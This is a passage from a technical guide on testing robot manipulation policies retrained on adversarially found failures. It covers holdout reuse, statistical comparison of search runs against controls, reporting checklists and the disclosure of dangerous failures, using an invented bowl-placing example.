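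The developers then freeze policy 5, and the testers run the final search on it and on the base policy. Suppose the search finds eight clusters of failures in policy 5, and five of them involve pushes, a family that nobody had used in retraining. Those eight clusters are the result for policy 5. The developers can retrain on them, but the next policy needs a new final search.

A log of what the testers disclose makes the separation enforceable. Each entry records the date, the policy version, the search run, the exact answer given and everyone who received it. The log should also include informal remarks, because a tester who asks the developers whether anyone has tried the policy in dim light has disclosed part of the test.

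### How quickly a reused test wears out

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which an analyst repeatedly checks models against one fixed held-out dataset. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed that this can inflate the held-out score even when the data are pure noise. They generated 10,000 random variables and random labels, so no model could truly beat 50% accuracy. An analyst picked the 500 variables that correlated best with the labels in the training data, keeping only those whose correlation also held up in the held-out data. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on that held-out data and about 50% on fresh data.

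Thresholdout limits what each check of the held-out data reveals. If a model's training and held-out scores are close, the analyst gets only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the held-out score with random noise added. Each of these noisy answers uses up part of a fixed budget, and the analyst gets no more answers once the budget runs out.

Thresholdout's formal guarantee needs far more data than robot testers have. Dwork and colleagues' theorem requires about a million held-out examples for ten questions, with the smallest possible budget and an error of at most ten percentage points with 95% confidence. They don't intend the settings in the proof for direct use, and Thresholdout worked in their experiment with 10,000 examples and looser settings.

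A related argument in the same paper is more useful here because it only requires counting. If the answers so far total k bits, the analyst could have seen at most 2ᵏ different histories, so the chance of a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be for a single question. Five yes-or-no answers multiply it by at most 32, which raises a 0.01% risk to at most 0.32%. But a single failure in the bowl task consists of 25 numbers, and stating each to within 1% of its range takes about 166 bits. A factor of 2¹⁶⁶ is too large for the bound to be useful.

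Strictly, the argument covers data sampled before the first question, such as a fixed list of random scenes. It applies only by analogy to a search that picks new scenes for each policy. Developers can't memorise those scenes in advance, but they can learn what sort of scene the search tends to pick.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a rule for machine learning competitions in which teams repeatedly submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The rule releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't learn from small chance differences. The testers in the bowl example did much the same when they disclosed only whether a policy was clearly better.

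Blum and Hardt attacked an ordinary leaderboard by submitting sets of random guesses for 4,000 hidden labels, keeping the sets that happened to score better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. The combination scored well above chance on those 4,000 labels but no better than chance on 8,000 others. A version of the attack tailored to the Ladder inflated its score only slightly. Few developers would do this deliberately, but keeping every small change that happens to raise a validation score has a similar effect.

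Several teams can also pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, for a given accuracy, the Ladder needs test data in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If four groups in one company use the same validation search, the company should therefore count their disclosures together in the log.

### Choosing a policy is not the same as training it

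In practice, reusing a test set often causes much less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting to the public leaderboard in a real competition with 1,785 usable submissions from 200 teams. They suggest that analysts who only check whether their latest model scores well above their previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

Image recognition gives similar evidence. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models were less accurate on the new images but ranked in nearly the same order, so the reuse had apparently not caused worse models to rank highest.

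This is a fair argument against treating a validation search as spoiled after a few comparisons. It doesn't extend to retraining on test failures, because in the cases it is based on, people had used the test mainly to choose between models they had trained on other data.

Choosing the policy with the best test score inflates that score only through luck. Suppose ten retrained policies all truly succeed 80% of the time, and each gets 400 independent rollouts. The highest score will be about 83% on average, three points too high. Training on the test failures can inflate scores far more, because it can change the policy's behaviour in each test scene separately. The gains on Goel and colleagues' deformed plugs were many times larger than three points. Developers can therefore use the same test to choose among candidates a fair number of times, but it stops being a held-out test as soon as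 its failures are used for training.

### When a failure is too dangerous to withhold

Keeping the search's findings secret can put people at risk. Suppose the final search shows that dim light makes an arm swing toward anyone beside it, and an earlier version of the policy is already running in a warehouse. Withholding that from the developers to keep the test's statistics valid would be indefensible.

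The teams should agree on a rule before the search starts. None of the studies above tests one, but a workable version could be:

1. Define a dangerous failure in advance, for example any contact with a person above a stated force, in a condition that a robot in use could meet.
2. Give the decision to someone outside both teams, such as a safety officer, with a deadline of one working day.
3. Tell the people who operate the robots immediately, so that they can slow them, restrict them or switch them off.
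4. Release the failure to the developers, with the recordings and any related failures, and log the release.
5. Retire the search that found it and replace it before testing the next policy.

Telling operators first reduces the immediate danger without retraining, and sometimes a speed limit or better lighting is enough until the test is over. Developers should get the details at once if they need them to find the cause or check other versions.

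Testers will be more willing to release failures if they have a spare final search ready, with its own algorithms, starting points and budget. Without one, each release threatens the whole evaluation, which gives testers a reason to decide that a failure isn't dangerous enough to release. The outside decision-maker also guards against developers calling ordinary failures dangerous to get more training data.

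The original result stays on record after a release. If the developers lack the resources for a replacement search, they can still fix the fault and retest it, but they can then claim only that they fixed that fault.

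## Counting failures and comparing policies

Suppose a search finds 46 failures in the base policy and 9 in the retrained one. Both counts depend on which scenes the search tried, so they aren't failure rates, and the drop doesn't establish an 80% improvement. The counts may also include the same weakness many times, since CMA-ES in particular tends to return clusters of similar scenes.

For a sounder comparison, the tester first confirms each reported failure on new rollouts, then groups related failures and compares the policies using searches with equal budgets. For example, in an invented version of the bowl task, the tester runs ten independent searches against each policy, with the same algorithm and settings but new random seeds and starting points each time. Each search has 2,000 rollouts, enough to try 500 scenes four times each.

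### Confirming each failure

Four rollouts per scene are too few to tell a weakness from bad luck, and a search tends to pick out the unlucky scenes. Results also vary when the same policy is tested again. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated an unchanged evaluation of one VLA ten times, and the mean success rate fluctuated by 8 to 10%. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) found that two tests of the same policy on a real arm differed by two successes in ten on average. For a policy that succeeds half the time, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8.

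After each search in the example, the tester takes the five scenes with the highest recorded failure rates, choosing the earliest if several tie, and runs the policy 20 more times in each. A failure counts as confirmed if it recurs in at least 10 of those 20 rollouts. The tester rechecks exactly five scenes after every search, because rechecking more for one policy would give that policy more chances to fail the check by bad luck.

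A scene where the policy's true failure rate is 20% passes this check in about 0.3% of cases. At a true rate of 30% it passes in 5% of cases, at 50% in 59%, and at 70% in 98%. The rule therefore suits scenes where the policy fails about half the time or more, but it would nearly always miss one where the arm hits someone once in ten attempts. For dangerous failures, it might be better to require at least 3 failures in 60 rollouts, which confirms a 10% failure rate about 95% of the time and a 1% rate only about 2% of the time.

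As with any scenes kept for passing a threshold, estimating a confirmed scene's failure rate takes a further batch of rollouts.

### Grouping related failures

The tester confirms failures in 46 of the base policy's 50 scenes and 9 of the retrained policy's 50. The tester then pools all 55 failures, hides which policy each came from, and groups them with one distance threshold, as when splitting failures between training and testing. Grouping each policy's failures separately would make it easy to split one set more finely than the other.

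For a borderline pair of failures, the tester can try a few scenes spaced evenly between the two. If the policy fails in all of them, the pair belongs to one weak region. If it succeeds in any, the two failures probably belong to separate regions, although a single curved region can also produce this result.

Zhao and colleagues built a form of grouping into Q-DEG, whose objective counts only the highest failure rate in each square of its map. But each policy needs its own map, so the number of filled squares before retraining can't be compared with the number after.

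Groups should also record how the robot failed, because policies with similar success rates can need different repairs. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested two policies that put an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and the second in 14. Six of the first policy's seven failures were in grasping, while the second policy picked up the bar every time and failed only afterwards.

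In the bowl example, the base policy's failures form seven groups and the retrained policy's form three. These group counts are more informative than the failure counts of 46 and 9, but a group can be large or tiny, and the number of groups still depends on how well the search explored.

### Comparing the runs

Search runs are the fairest unit to count because the ten runs are independent of one another. Scenes within a run aren't independent, because the optimiser used earlier results to choose later scenes.

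| | Base policy | Retrained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenes sent for confirmation | 50 | 50 |
| Confirmed failures | 46 | 9 |
| Groups of related failures | 7 | 3 |
| Runs that found a confirmed failure | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 95% interval for the chance that another run finds one | 69–100% | 12–74% |

The last row gives Clopper-Pearson intervals. These exclude a chance q only if, given q, the probability of a result at least as high as the observed one, or of one at least as low, is below 2.5%. For ten out of ten, the lower limit is 69%, the value of q for which q¹⁰ = 0.025.

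Fisher's exact test checks whether the two policies differ. Across both policies, 14 runs found a confirmed failure and six didn't. If the policy made no difference, those six clean runs could fall anywhere among the 20, and the chance that all six would belong to the retrained policy is

C(10,6) / C(20,6) = 210 / 38,760 = 0.0054.

Adding the probability of the equally unlikely opposite result gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.011, so the retrained policy is very probably harder to break with this search. It is uncertain how much harder, because the chance that another search run breaks it could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

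Treating the 50 scenes as independent would give a far smaller p-value, but that would count the same discovery several times.

Suppose instead that all ten runs against the retrained policy had found nothing. If each run had a chance q of finding a confirmed failure, ten clean runs would have probability (1 − q)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when q is 26%, so the tester could say with 95% confidence only that the next run has at most a 26% chance of finding one. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 clean runs, or 118,000 rollouts. Even then, the limit would apply only to further runs of the same search, and a different algorithm might find a failure on its first run.

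### A clean random sample

The tester also draws 300 scenes at random from a stated distribution, such as the bowl positions, lighting and camera angles recorded in one kitchen. The retrained policy runs once in each scene and never fails. If its failure rate were r, the chance of no failures in 300 runs would be (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when r is about 1%. The policy's failure rate on that distribution is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence.

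The calculation needs 300 separately drawn scenes. With 75 scenes and four rollouts in each, the limit could be as weak as 3.9%, because all four rollouts in a scene may have the same outcome.

This result is compatible with four of ten searches finding a failure. Suppose the policy has one weak region, covering one in 10,000 of the kitchen's scenes, where it fails 80% of the time. Its overall failure rate is then 0.008%, or one failure in 12,500 rollouts. A random sample of 300 scenes would include the region about 3% of the time, and a sample of 500 about 5% of the time. But if failures become gradually more common near the region, a search can follow them toward it and could well find it in four runs out of ten.

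At that rate, a robot making 20 attempts a day would fail about once every 20 months, while a fleet making 200,000 attempts a day would fail about 16 times a day.

### Rollouts to the first confirmed failure

The tester can record how long each run took to find a failure, as well as whether it found one. This is the number of search rollouts the run had used when it first tried a scene that later passed confirmation. Suppose the ten runs against the base policy took 80, 120, 160, 200, 240, 280, 360, 440, 600 and 920 rollouts, with a median of 260. The four successful runs against the retrained policy took 600, 1,000, 1,400 and 1,800. The other six reached 2,000 without finding a confirmed failure.

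Those six search times are censored, meaning that each is known only to be above 2,000 rollouts. Leaving them out gives an average of 1,200 rollouts for the retrained policy, which is too low because it omits every run that found no failure within the limit. Entering them as 2,000 raises the average to 1,680, which still underestimates the average for a search with no limit. The median is above 2,000, because fewer than half of the runs had found a failure by then.

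If runs end at different times, the tester can use the Kaplan-Meier method. Each time a run finds a failure, the tester multiplies the estimated share of clean runs by the fraction of the runs still going that stayed clean. For example, if one of the six clean runs had crashed at 1,200 rollouts, the estimated share still clean at 2,000 would be

9/10 × 8/9 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 0.57.

The chance of finding a failure within 2,000 rollouts is then 43%. Counting the crashed run as a full run with no failures would give 40%, and dropping it would give 44%. The difference is small here but grows if many runs end early.

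The method assumes that the reason a run ended was unrelated to how close it was to a failure. Simulator crashes may meet this assumption, unless difficult scenes cause them. A tester who abandons runs that look unpromising violates it. If the assumption holds, a log-rank test, which is designed for censored times, can be used to compare the base and retrained policies.

### Adding runs after seeing the result

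If the first ten runs had given a p-value of 0.08 and the tester had made five more and tested again, the second test would have added another chance of a false positive. Each extra look at the data does this. With five evenly spaced looks and a standard 5% test at each, the chance of at least one false positive is roughly 14%.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP to deal with this problem. The tester fixes a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate. STEP computes in advance whether to stop or continue for every possible tally of successes after each pair of trials. It spreads the permitted false-positive risk over the whole sequence, so the tester can check the results after every pair without exceeding the chosen rate.

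In a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. The STEP test, set to a maximum of 50 trials per policy, would have stopped after 19. It needs many more trials when the success rates are closer. One policy succeeded in 68% of trials when distracting objects were present in a fifth of them, and in 59% when the objects were more common. With 100 trials in each condition, the test could not reach a decision. If those were the true rates, it would need a limit of about 500 trials per condition.

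STEP handles only success and failure. In *Beyond Binary Success*, Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to any score between 0 and 1. Their method, N-SCORE, keeps a running total of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies X by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets before seeing the pair. If the new policy is no better, this multiplier is at most 1 on average, and X then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore stop and declare an improvement whenever X gets to 20.

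In the bowl example, each search run can serve as one trial, scoring 1 if it is clean and 0 if it finds a confirmed failure. Pairing the ten runs against each policy gives six pairs that favour the retrained policy and four ties. With ξ held at 0.5, X reaches 1.5⁶, or 11.4, which isn't enough, although Fisher's test on the same runs gave a p-value of 0.011. Being free to stop at any time has a cost. Two more favourable pairs would raise X to 25.6. (N-SCORE adjusts ξ as results come in, so its own total would differ.)

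The tester can recover some of that loss by scoring each run as the number of rollouts before its first confirmed failure, divided by 2,000, with clean runs scoring 1. The average would be 0.17 for the base policy and 0.84 for the retrained one. In simulated robot tasks, Snyder and colleagues found that scores with partial credit needed about 70% fewer trials than a fixed-size test, while recording only success or failure needed 25 to 35% fewer.

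Both methods assume independent trials. Whole search runs satisfy this if each starts afresh, but the individual rollouts inside an adaptive search don't.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Random sampling is a slow way to measure a failure rate of 0.008%. Seeing even 100 failures would take about 1.25 million rollouts. Importance sampling, with the reweighting described earlier, needs far fewer. The estimate is

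(1/n) × Σ wᵢfᵢ,

where n is the number of rollouts, fᵢ is 1 if rollout i failed and 0 if it didn't, and the weight wᵢ is the natural probability of the scene divided by the probability with which the tester sampled it.

Rollouts from the search are awkward to use for counting failures or comparing policies. CMA-ES changes its sampling distribution after every batch, and the repair step moves objects, so the probability of generating a particular scene is hard to calculate. It is simpler to use the search only to locate weak regions, then fix a sampling distribution and draw new scenes from it.

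Suppose the tester draws 500 scenes from the weak region and 500 from the kitchen's natural distribution, mixed together. A scene in the region is about 5,000 times as likely in this sample as in the kitchen, so its weight is about 0.0002. Scenes elsewhere are half as likely and have a weight of 2. If the policy fails in 400 of the 500 scenes from the region and nowhere else, the estimate is

400 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00008,

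or 0.008%. A thousand rollouts have measured this region's contribution to within a few per cent of its value.

Importance sampling gives precise estimates for known weaknesses, but unknown ones still require a large random sample. The 500 natural scenes contained no failures, which only limits the failure rate in the rest of the kitchen to about 0.6%, or 75 times the estimate. A single failure there would have added 0.2 percentage points to the estimate.

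Disturbances that change during a rollout add another difficulty, because the weight is then a product with one factor for each time step. After 200 steps, the weight is about 0.00004 if every factor is 0.95 and about 17,000 if every factor is 1.05. Andam and colleagues describe weights that collapse to zero or explode, though they used importance sampling to train policies rather than to estimate failure rates. They multiplied over shorter stretches and capped or rescaled the weights. Capping and rescaling can make the estimate more stable but introduce some bias, so anyone who uses them for a safety estimate should check how much the answer changes with the cap.

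### Failure types that nobody has found

The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses rare observations to judge how much remains unseen. In a random sample of n failures, the share of future failures that will be of a new type is approximately

N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of types that appeared exactly once. If random rollouts of the base policy produced 50 failures of nine types, and four of those types appeared once, about 8% of future failures would be of a type not yet seen. Many one-off types suggest that there are more to find.

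The formula can't be applied to the retrained policy's 300 random rollouts, because none of them failed. The search's failures can't be used instead, because the formula assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. After CMA-ES finds a failure, it returns to the same area and finds more of the same type. Suppose it reports 120 failures of three types, with 90 of one, 29 of another and one of the third. The formula gives 1/120, or less than 1%, which would suggest that almost nothing is left to find, even though the optimiser has mostly stayed in two areas. Q-DEG tends to cause the opposite error, because it looks for failures unlike those it already has and so collects many types that appear only once.

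A modified version counts runs instead of failures. If N₁ is now the number of types that exactly one of m independent runs found, another run should find about N₁/m new types on average. Suppose that in ten runs against the retrained policy, two runs found the same type of failure and two others each found a type that no other run found. Then N₁ is 2, and an eleventh run should find about 0.2 new types, or about one new type per five runs at first. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few discoveries, and it excludes any failure that this search can't reach.

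For this purpose, the tester should confirm one scene from every cluster a run reports, because the limit of five scenes per run could otherwise hide some failure types.

### Two control policies

For a fair comparison, the tester has to search the base policy again as a control, under the same conditions as the retrained one. Old results aren't enough, especially on hardware. Kress-Gazit and colleagues had a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting positions. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed all eight attempts from the same positions. If a developer had retrained the policy in between and tested only the new version, they would have blamed the retraining for the failures.

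The second control separates the effect of the found failures from that of extra training. It is a copy of the base policy trained for just as long, with the same settings, but without those failures. In their hardware trials, Zhao and colleagues trained the base policy for another 10,000 steps on its original demonstrations, as many steps as the copies retrained on hard scenes received. This matches the length of training but not the amount of new data. A stricter control would train on an equal number of new successful rollouts from randomly drawn scenes.

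Suppose the tester makes ten search runs against this control in the bowl example, and nine find a confirmed failure. Fisher's test comparing this result with four of ten for the retrained policy gives a p-value of 0.057. So there is fairly strong evidence that the retrained policy is harder to break than the base policy, but weaker evidence that the found failures were responsible for the improvement. The same proportions over 20 runs each would give a p-value of about 0.002, so if the developer wants to claim that the found failures were responsible, it would make sense to plan for more runs from the start.

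### One checkpoint or a training method

All the results so far concern a single retrained checkpoint (a saved set of a policy's weights). That is enough for a developer deciding whether to deploy it. But a claim that retraining on found failures makes policies more robust needs results from more than one checkpoint, because the same method can produce quite different ones.

*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) describes four copies of SmolVLA, a small VLA, trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. The copies started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten rollouts. Their errors in predicting actions on held-out data differed by only about 1%, so checking those errors would not have warned a developer about the difference in behavior.

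Other training methods give steadier results. *VLA-Retain* (2026) fine-tuned two VLAs on changed camera views, with three seeds for each. X-VLA improved by 70 to 74 percentage points on the camera changes but averaged 4 to 7 points worse on other kinds of change. OpenVLA-OFT improved slightly on those other changes in all three runs. The side effects of this fine-tuning therefore seem to depend on the model rather than the seed.

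When two methods perform similarly, a single run of each can rank them in the wrong order. *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026) trained two designs, EffVLA and OFT, with five seeds each. EffVLA averaged 79.0% and OFT 77.9%, and EffVLA scored higher for every seed. But EffVLA's worst run scored 77.2% and OFT's best scored 79.0%, so comparing only those two runs would have favored OFT.

One training run can be enough to compare checkpoints. The towel-folding policies that STEP separated were an early and a late checkpoint from the same run. The result shows that the later checkpoint was better, but not how reliably the same amount of extra training would help in another run.

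To make a claim about the method in the bowl example, the developer could retrain five copies with different seeds. If the claim includes the training search, each copy also needs its own search for failures to train on. Suppose the tester makes ten test runs against each copy, and 4, 2, 7, 3 and 9 of them find a confirmed failure, for a total of 25 out of 50. Treating all 50 runs as independent gives an interval of about 36 to 64%, but runs against the same copy share the chance effects of that copy's training, so they aren't independent. Treating the five copies as the sample, with a standard t-interval, gives 14 to 86%.

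Most of that uncertainty comes from differences between the copies. Making 20 test runs against each copy would narrow the interval only slightly, from 36 to about 34 points either side of the average. Retraining ten copies and making ten runs against each would narrow it to about 21.

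## Reporting the result

In the bowl example, the tester computed intervals and p-values from ten search runs per policy. Another team can't check them without knowing which policies the tester ran, what the searches could change and what counted as a failure. A report has to state those facts, along with anything that makes the result weaker than it looks.

### What to include

A complete report has ten items, in this order:

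1. The exact policy version. The entry gives the fingerprint of the frozen weights and control software. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes a "harness card" that also records whether the world pauses while the model computes. In a simulator that pauses, a slow policy pays no penalty for its slowness.
2. The failures that entered training. The developer states how many the training search found, how many went into retraining, and why the others didn't. The checklist in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) lists failure and recovery data separately from demonstrations, and covers which parts of the model the developer updated.
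3. The perturbation space, success criterion and feasibility rule. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall three of their own team watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and tip the cup over while putting it down. Two of them called it a failure and one a success. They recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criterion and someone else apply it, which exposes gaps in the wording.
4. How the test search differs from the training search in algorithm, seeds, settings, simulator and team. "No difference" is a valid entry. The tester lists every setting tried. Andam and colleagues note that earlier evaluations often omit both the tuned settings and the range searched.
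5. The searchers' access to weights, activations, training data and old failures.
6. The search budget, including confirmation rollouts and abandoned runs.
7. The checks that the search worked, including any that it failed.
8. Confirmed failures by group, with the number of runs that found each group and enough detail to recreate the scenes.
9. Results for the control policies and under nominal conditions, as counts. In a pancake-flipping test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, one policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts and another in 11 of 17. They estimate an 11% chance that the second is really the better one. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, almost no doubt would remain, so a reader who sees only percentages can't tell how much to believe.
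10. Departures from the plan, with dates and reasons. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) offers a useful precedent, since it prints results that rest on weaker evidence but excludes them from its strict ranking claims.

The tester should also release the code and the tested checkpoint where possible. Carlini and colleagues report that the researchers who re-examined the ICLR 2018 defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating them.

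### A specimen report

The search counts below are those of the bowl example, and the other details are equally invented.

#### Fresh search of the retrained bowl policy

Within 2,000 rollouts, 4 of 10 search runs found a confirmed failure in the retrained policy, compared with 10 of 10 for the base policy (p = 0.011). Nine of 10 runs found one in a control policy that had the same amount of extra training but without the found failures. The difference between the retrained policy and this control is less certain (p = 0.057).

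| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Policy | One checkpoint, fingerprint 7c1e04, with control software 4.2 |
| 2. Training failures | The training search found 158. The developers trained on 96, set aside 24 in separate clusters, and left out 38 because the base policy never succeeded there |
| 3. Limits and rules | Placement, lighting and camera pose, with up to 10 degrees of tilt. Success means the correct bowl rests on the plate, released, within 60 seconds. Testers discard only scenes shown to be impossible |
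| 4. Differences | Training search: Q-DEG from the default layout. Test search: CMA-ES from random starting points, with new seeds and settings. Same simulator; a different team in the same company |
| 5. Access | Rollouts and the list of training failures, but no weights or activations |
| 6. Budget | Ten runs of 2,000 rollouts per policy, then 20 confirmation rollouts in each of five scenes per run. Total for three policies: 63,000 |
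| 7. Checks | The search found a planted weakness filling 1/10,000 of the space in 7 of 10 runs; 500 random scenes would hit it about 5% of the time. Doubling the budget of the six clean runs produced a failure in one of them |
| 8. Confirmed failures | Nine scenes in three groups. Low light from the left, gripper misses the rim: five scenes, two runs. Tilted camera, bowl dropped: three scenes, one run. Bowl touching the plate, gripper jams: one scene, one run, not yet shown to be possible |
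| 9. Controls and nominal conditions | Base policy: 46 confirmed scenes in seven groups. Default tasks: 1 failure in 400 rollouts for the base policy and 3 in 400 for the retrained one. Random kitchen scenes: no failures in 300 for the retrained policy; base policy not run |
| 10. Departures | The plan included a second algorithm. The team dropped it for lack of time, before seeing any results |

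The test was limited to one algorithm, one simulator and one checkpoint, with no hardware trials. The searchers had no access to the weights and did not target the 38 scenes that the developers left out, so the search was not adaptive. Doubling the budget turned up an extra failure, which suggests that 2,000 rollouts were too few. The chance that another run finds a failure could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

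#### What another team could check

The report has to include the feasibility rule because a decision about one scene can change the conclusion. If the testers had discarded the scene with the jammed gripper as impossible, only 3 of 10 runs would count against the retrained policy. If the control's count stayed at nine, the p-value for that comparison would fall from 0.057 to 0.020, and the developers could then claim that the found failures were responsible for the improvement.

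Repeating the ten searches would be a weak check on the specimen. A second team could find failures in anywhere from none to nine of its ten runs without differing significantly from the original four, by Fisher's test at the 5% level. Replaying the nine listed scenes is far more informative and takes only a few hundred rollouts. If the policy rarely fails in them, something differs between the two teams' set-ups.

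### Matching the claim to the test

Each of the four tests supports a limited claim, and developers often state a broader one.

| Test | Strongest sentence that a good result supports | Common overstatement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat test | "The retrained policy succeeds on the failures it was trained on." | "The policy is robust." |
| Set-aside test | "The retraining also helps with failures of the base policy that we kept out of training." | "The policy handles unseen failures." |
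| Fresh search | "With this search, budget and set of limits, we found failures in the retrained policy less often than in the base policy." | "Retraining removed 80% of the failures." |
| Adaptive search | "People who knew how we retrained the policy searched for ways around the repair and found none within this budget and these limits." | "Nobody can make the policy fail." |

Saying that the set-aside test measures performance on "unseen failures" overstates the result. The policy hasn't seen those scenes, but a reader will take the phrase to include the retrained policy's own failures.

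The limits belong in the same sentence as the claim, since readers often quote a headline without the table beneath it. Stating them also protects the developer from unfair criticism. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside a defence's stated limits can be important research but doesn't break the defence. If the bowl policy fails at 30 degrees of camera tilt, the specimen's claim is still true, but a user whose camera might slip that far should know about the failure.

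### When the search finds nothing

Suppose all ten runs against the retrained policy had been clean. A suitable statement would be:

> Ten CMA-ES runs of 2,000 rollouts each, within the limits in item 3, found no scene in which the retrained policy failed at least 10 of 20 confirmation rollouts. In all ten runs against the base policy, the same search found a scene in which that policy failed at least 10 of 20.

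The second sentence matters because the first would also be true if the search were broken. The report can add the 26% upper limit on the chance that another such run finds a failure.

The report must also state the confirmation threshold, since it screens out failures that are rare but dangerous. The tester should therefore report how many of the rechecked scenes produced any failure, and describe each collision, even if it happened only once.

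A press release needs a shorter statement, such as "this search found no repeatable failures within its limits". "No known failures" would be wrong if the developers still had 38 scenes on file that the base policy always failed and that nobody had retried.

### When a result expires

A result applies to one policy on one robot under stated conditions. Changes to these have different consequences.

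| Change | What remains usable | What to run before repeating the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training, even on an unrelated task | The old failures, as a regression suite | A new search, since the weak spots may have moved |
| A new arm, gripper or camera mount | The list of scenes, after new feasibility checks | Ordinary tasks first, then a new search |
| Changed control software | The old failures, as a regression suite | A new search that includes situations where the new software intervenes |
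| Wider conditions of use | The claim within the old limits | A search of the added conditions, alone and combined with the old ones |

Widening the conditions slightly can add a lot of untested space. If a developer doubles the allowed range of one perturbation, the original search covers half of the new space, and if they double three ranges, it covers an eighth.

Conditions can also change unintentionally, as they did when the laboratory was reorganised and the shirt-folding policy stopped working. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) requires developers to monitor the assumptions behind a safety claim while the system is running. In its example, a car's pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight, so the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark. A kitchen robot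 could likewise use a light sensor and stop when the lighting goes beyond the limits in the report.

Sometimes a developer responds to a failure by narrowing the conditions of use instead of retraining. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, allows this, but the developer must argue that excluding those conditions doesn't itself create unacceptable risk, according to the scope text in GlobalSpec's *UL Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). A vehicle barred from snow still needs a safe response to unforecast snow, such as stopping in its lane, and evidence that this will be rare enough. An arm restricted to bright rooms likewise needs a safe response when a bulb fails.

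A better search can also make a result out of date even if the robot hasn't changed. The result remains true of the old search, but the developer should stop quoting it as the measure of the policy's robustness. Carlini and colleagues apply this rule to classifiers, saying that if a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack cut it to 80%, later papers should report 80%.

### Publishing dangerous failures

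Operators should know about a dangerous failure before the report appears. How much to tell everyone else depends largely on whether someone could cause the failure on purpose.

If dim light makes a robot arm swing wide, people who work near it need to know, and publishing the condition lets them avoid it. But if a particular sticker on the table makes the arm swing at whoever is standing there, publishing an image of the sticker shows people how to cause that deliberately. The image would also help other developers who built on the same base policy check their own robots.

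Keeping a failure secret is a poor long-term protection. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence may keep some information secret, but only if its owner can easily replace the secret and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A weakness in a policy meets neither condition. Changing it means retraining and retesting the policy, and anyone with a copy of the policy and a simulator can search for it. In the specimen, four of ten runs found a failure within 2,000 rollouts without access to the weights. Withholding details mainly gives the developer time to repair the policy, so the developer should set a date for releasing them.

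Until then, a public summary can contain:

- the kind of harm and how severe it could be;
- the conditions in broad terms, such as "a printed pattern on the work surface";
- how many runs found it, and how often it recurred in confirmation rollouts;
- which versions have the fault, and what operators should do;
- who has checked the full details, and when the developer will publish them.

The exact pattern, scene settings and seeds stay in a restricted annex, available to an independent assessor and to affected developers. Publishing a fingerprint of the annex lets readers confirm later that nobody edited it. The withheld failures must still count in the totals. If the specimen counted only two of its three groups of failures, readers would think the policy was safer than it is.

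For example, a summary might read: "One of three failure groups involves contact with a person and depends on a printed pattern. The failure recurred in 14 of 20 rollouts. Operators have covered the work surfaces, and we will publish the pattern by 1 March." This lets a reader judge how serious the problem is without giving enough detail to reproduce it.

### Existing checklists and standards

Several existing documents cover parts of this report. A robot developer can combine them, but has to add the items specific to retraining.

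The February 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues fits the search itself best. They ask for stated limits, adaptive attacks beyond those used in training, full attack settings, evidence that the attack works, and accuracy without an attack. But they wrote it for adversarial examples, mostly against image classifiers, so it doesn't cover physically impossible scenes or confirmation rollouts on a robot. They also call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient" and ask readers not to judge an evaluation by ticking them off.

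For the robot trials, Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend reporting when the trials took place, how the starting conditions relate to those in training, and how the robot failed. They include an example report. Their guidelines address starting conditions that people choose, so a report on a search also needs to state the search's budget, its algorithm and the policy it ran against.

Newer robot checklists help record versions and data but can leave the type of test unclear. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* includes an entry for "held-out rollouts", which could describe a set-aside test or a fresh search. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) lists resilience to adversarial inputs and full documentation of test scenarios among its readiness criteria. A developer could meet the wording of both with a well-documented repeat test.

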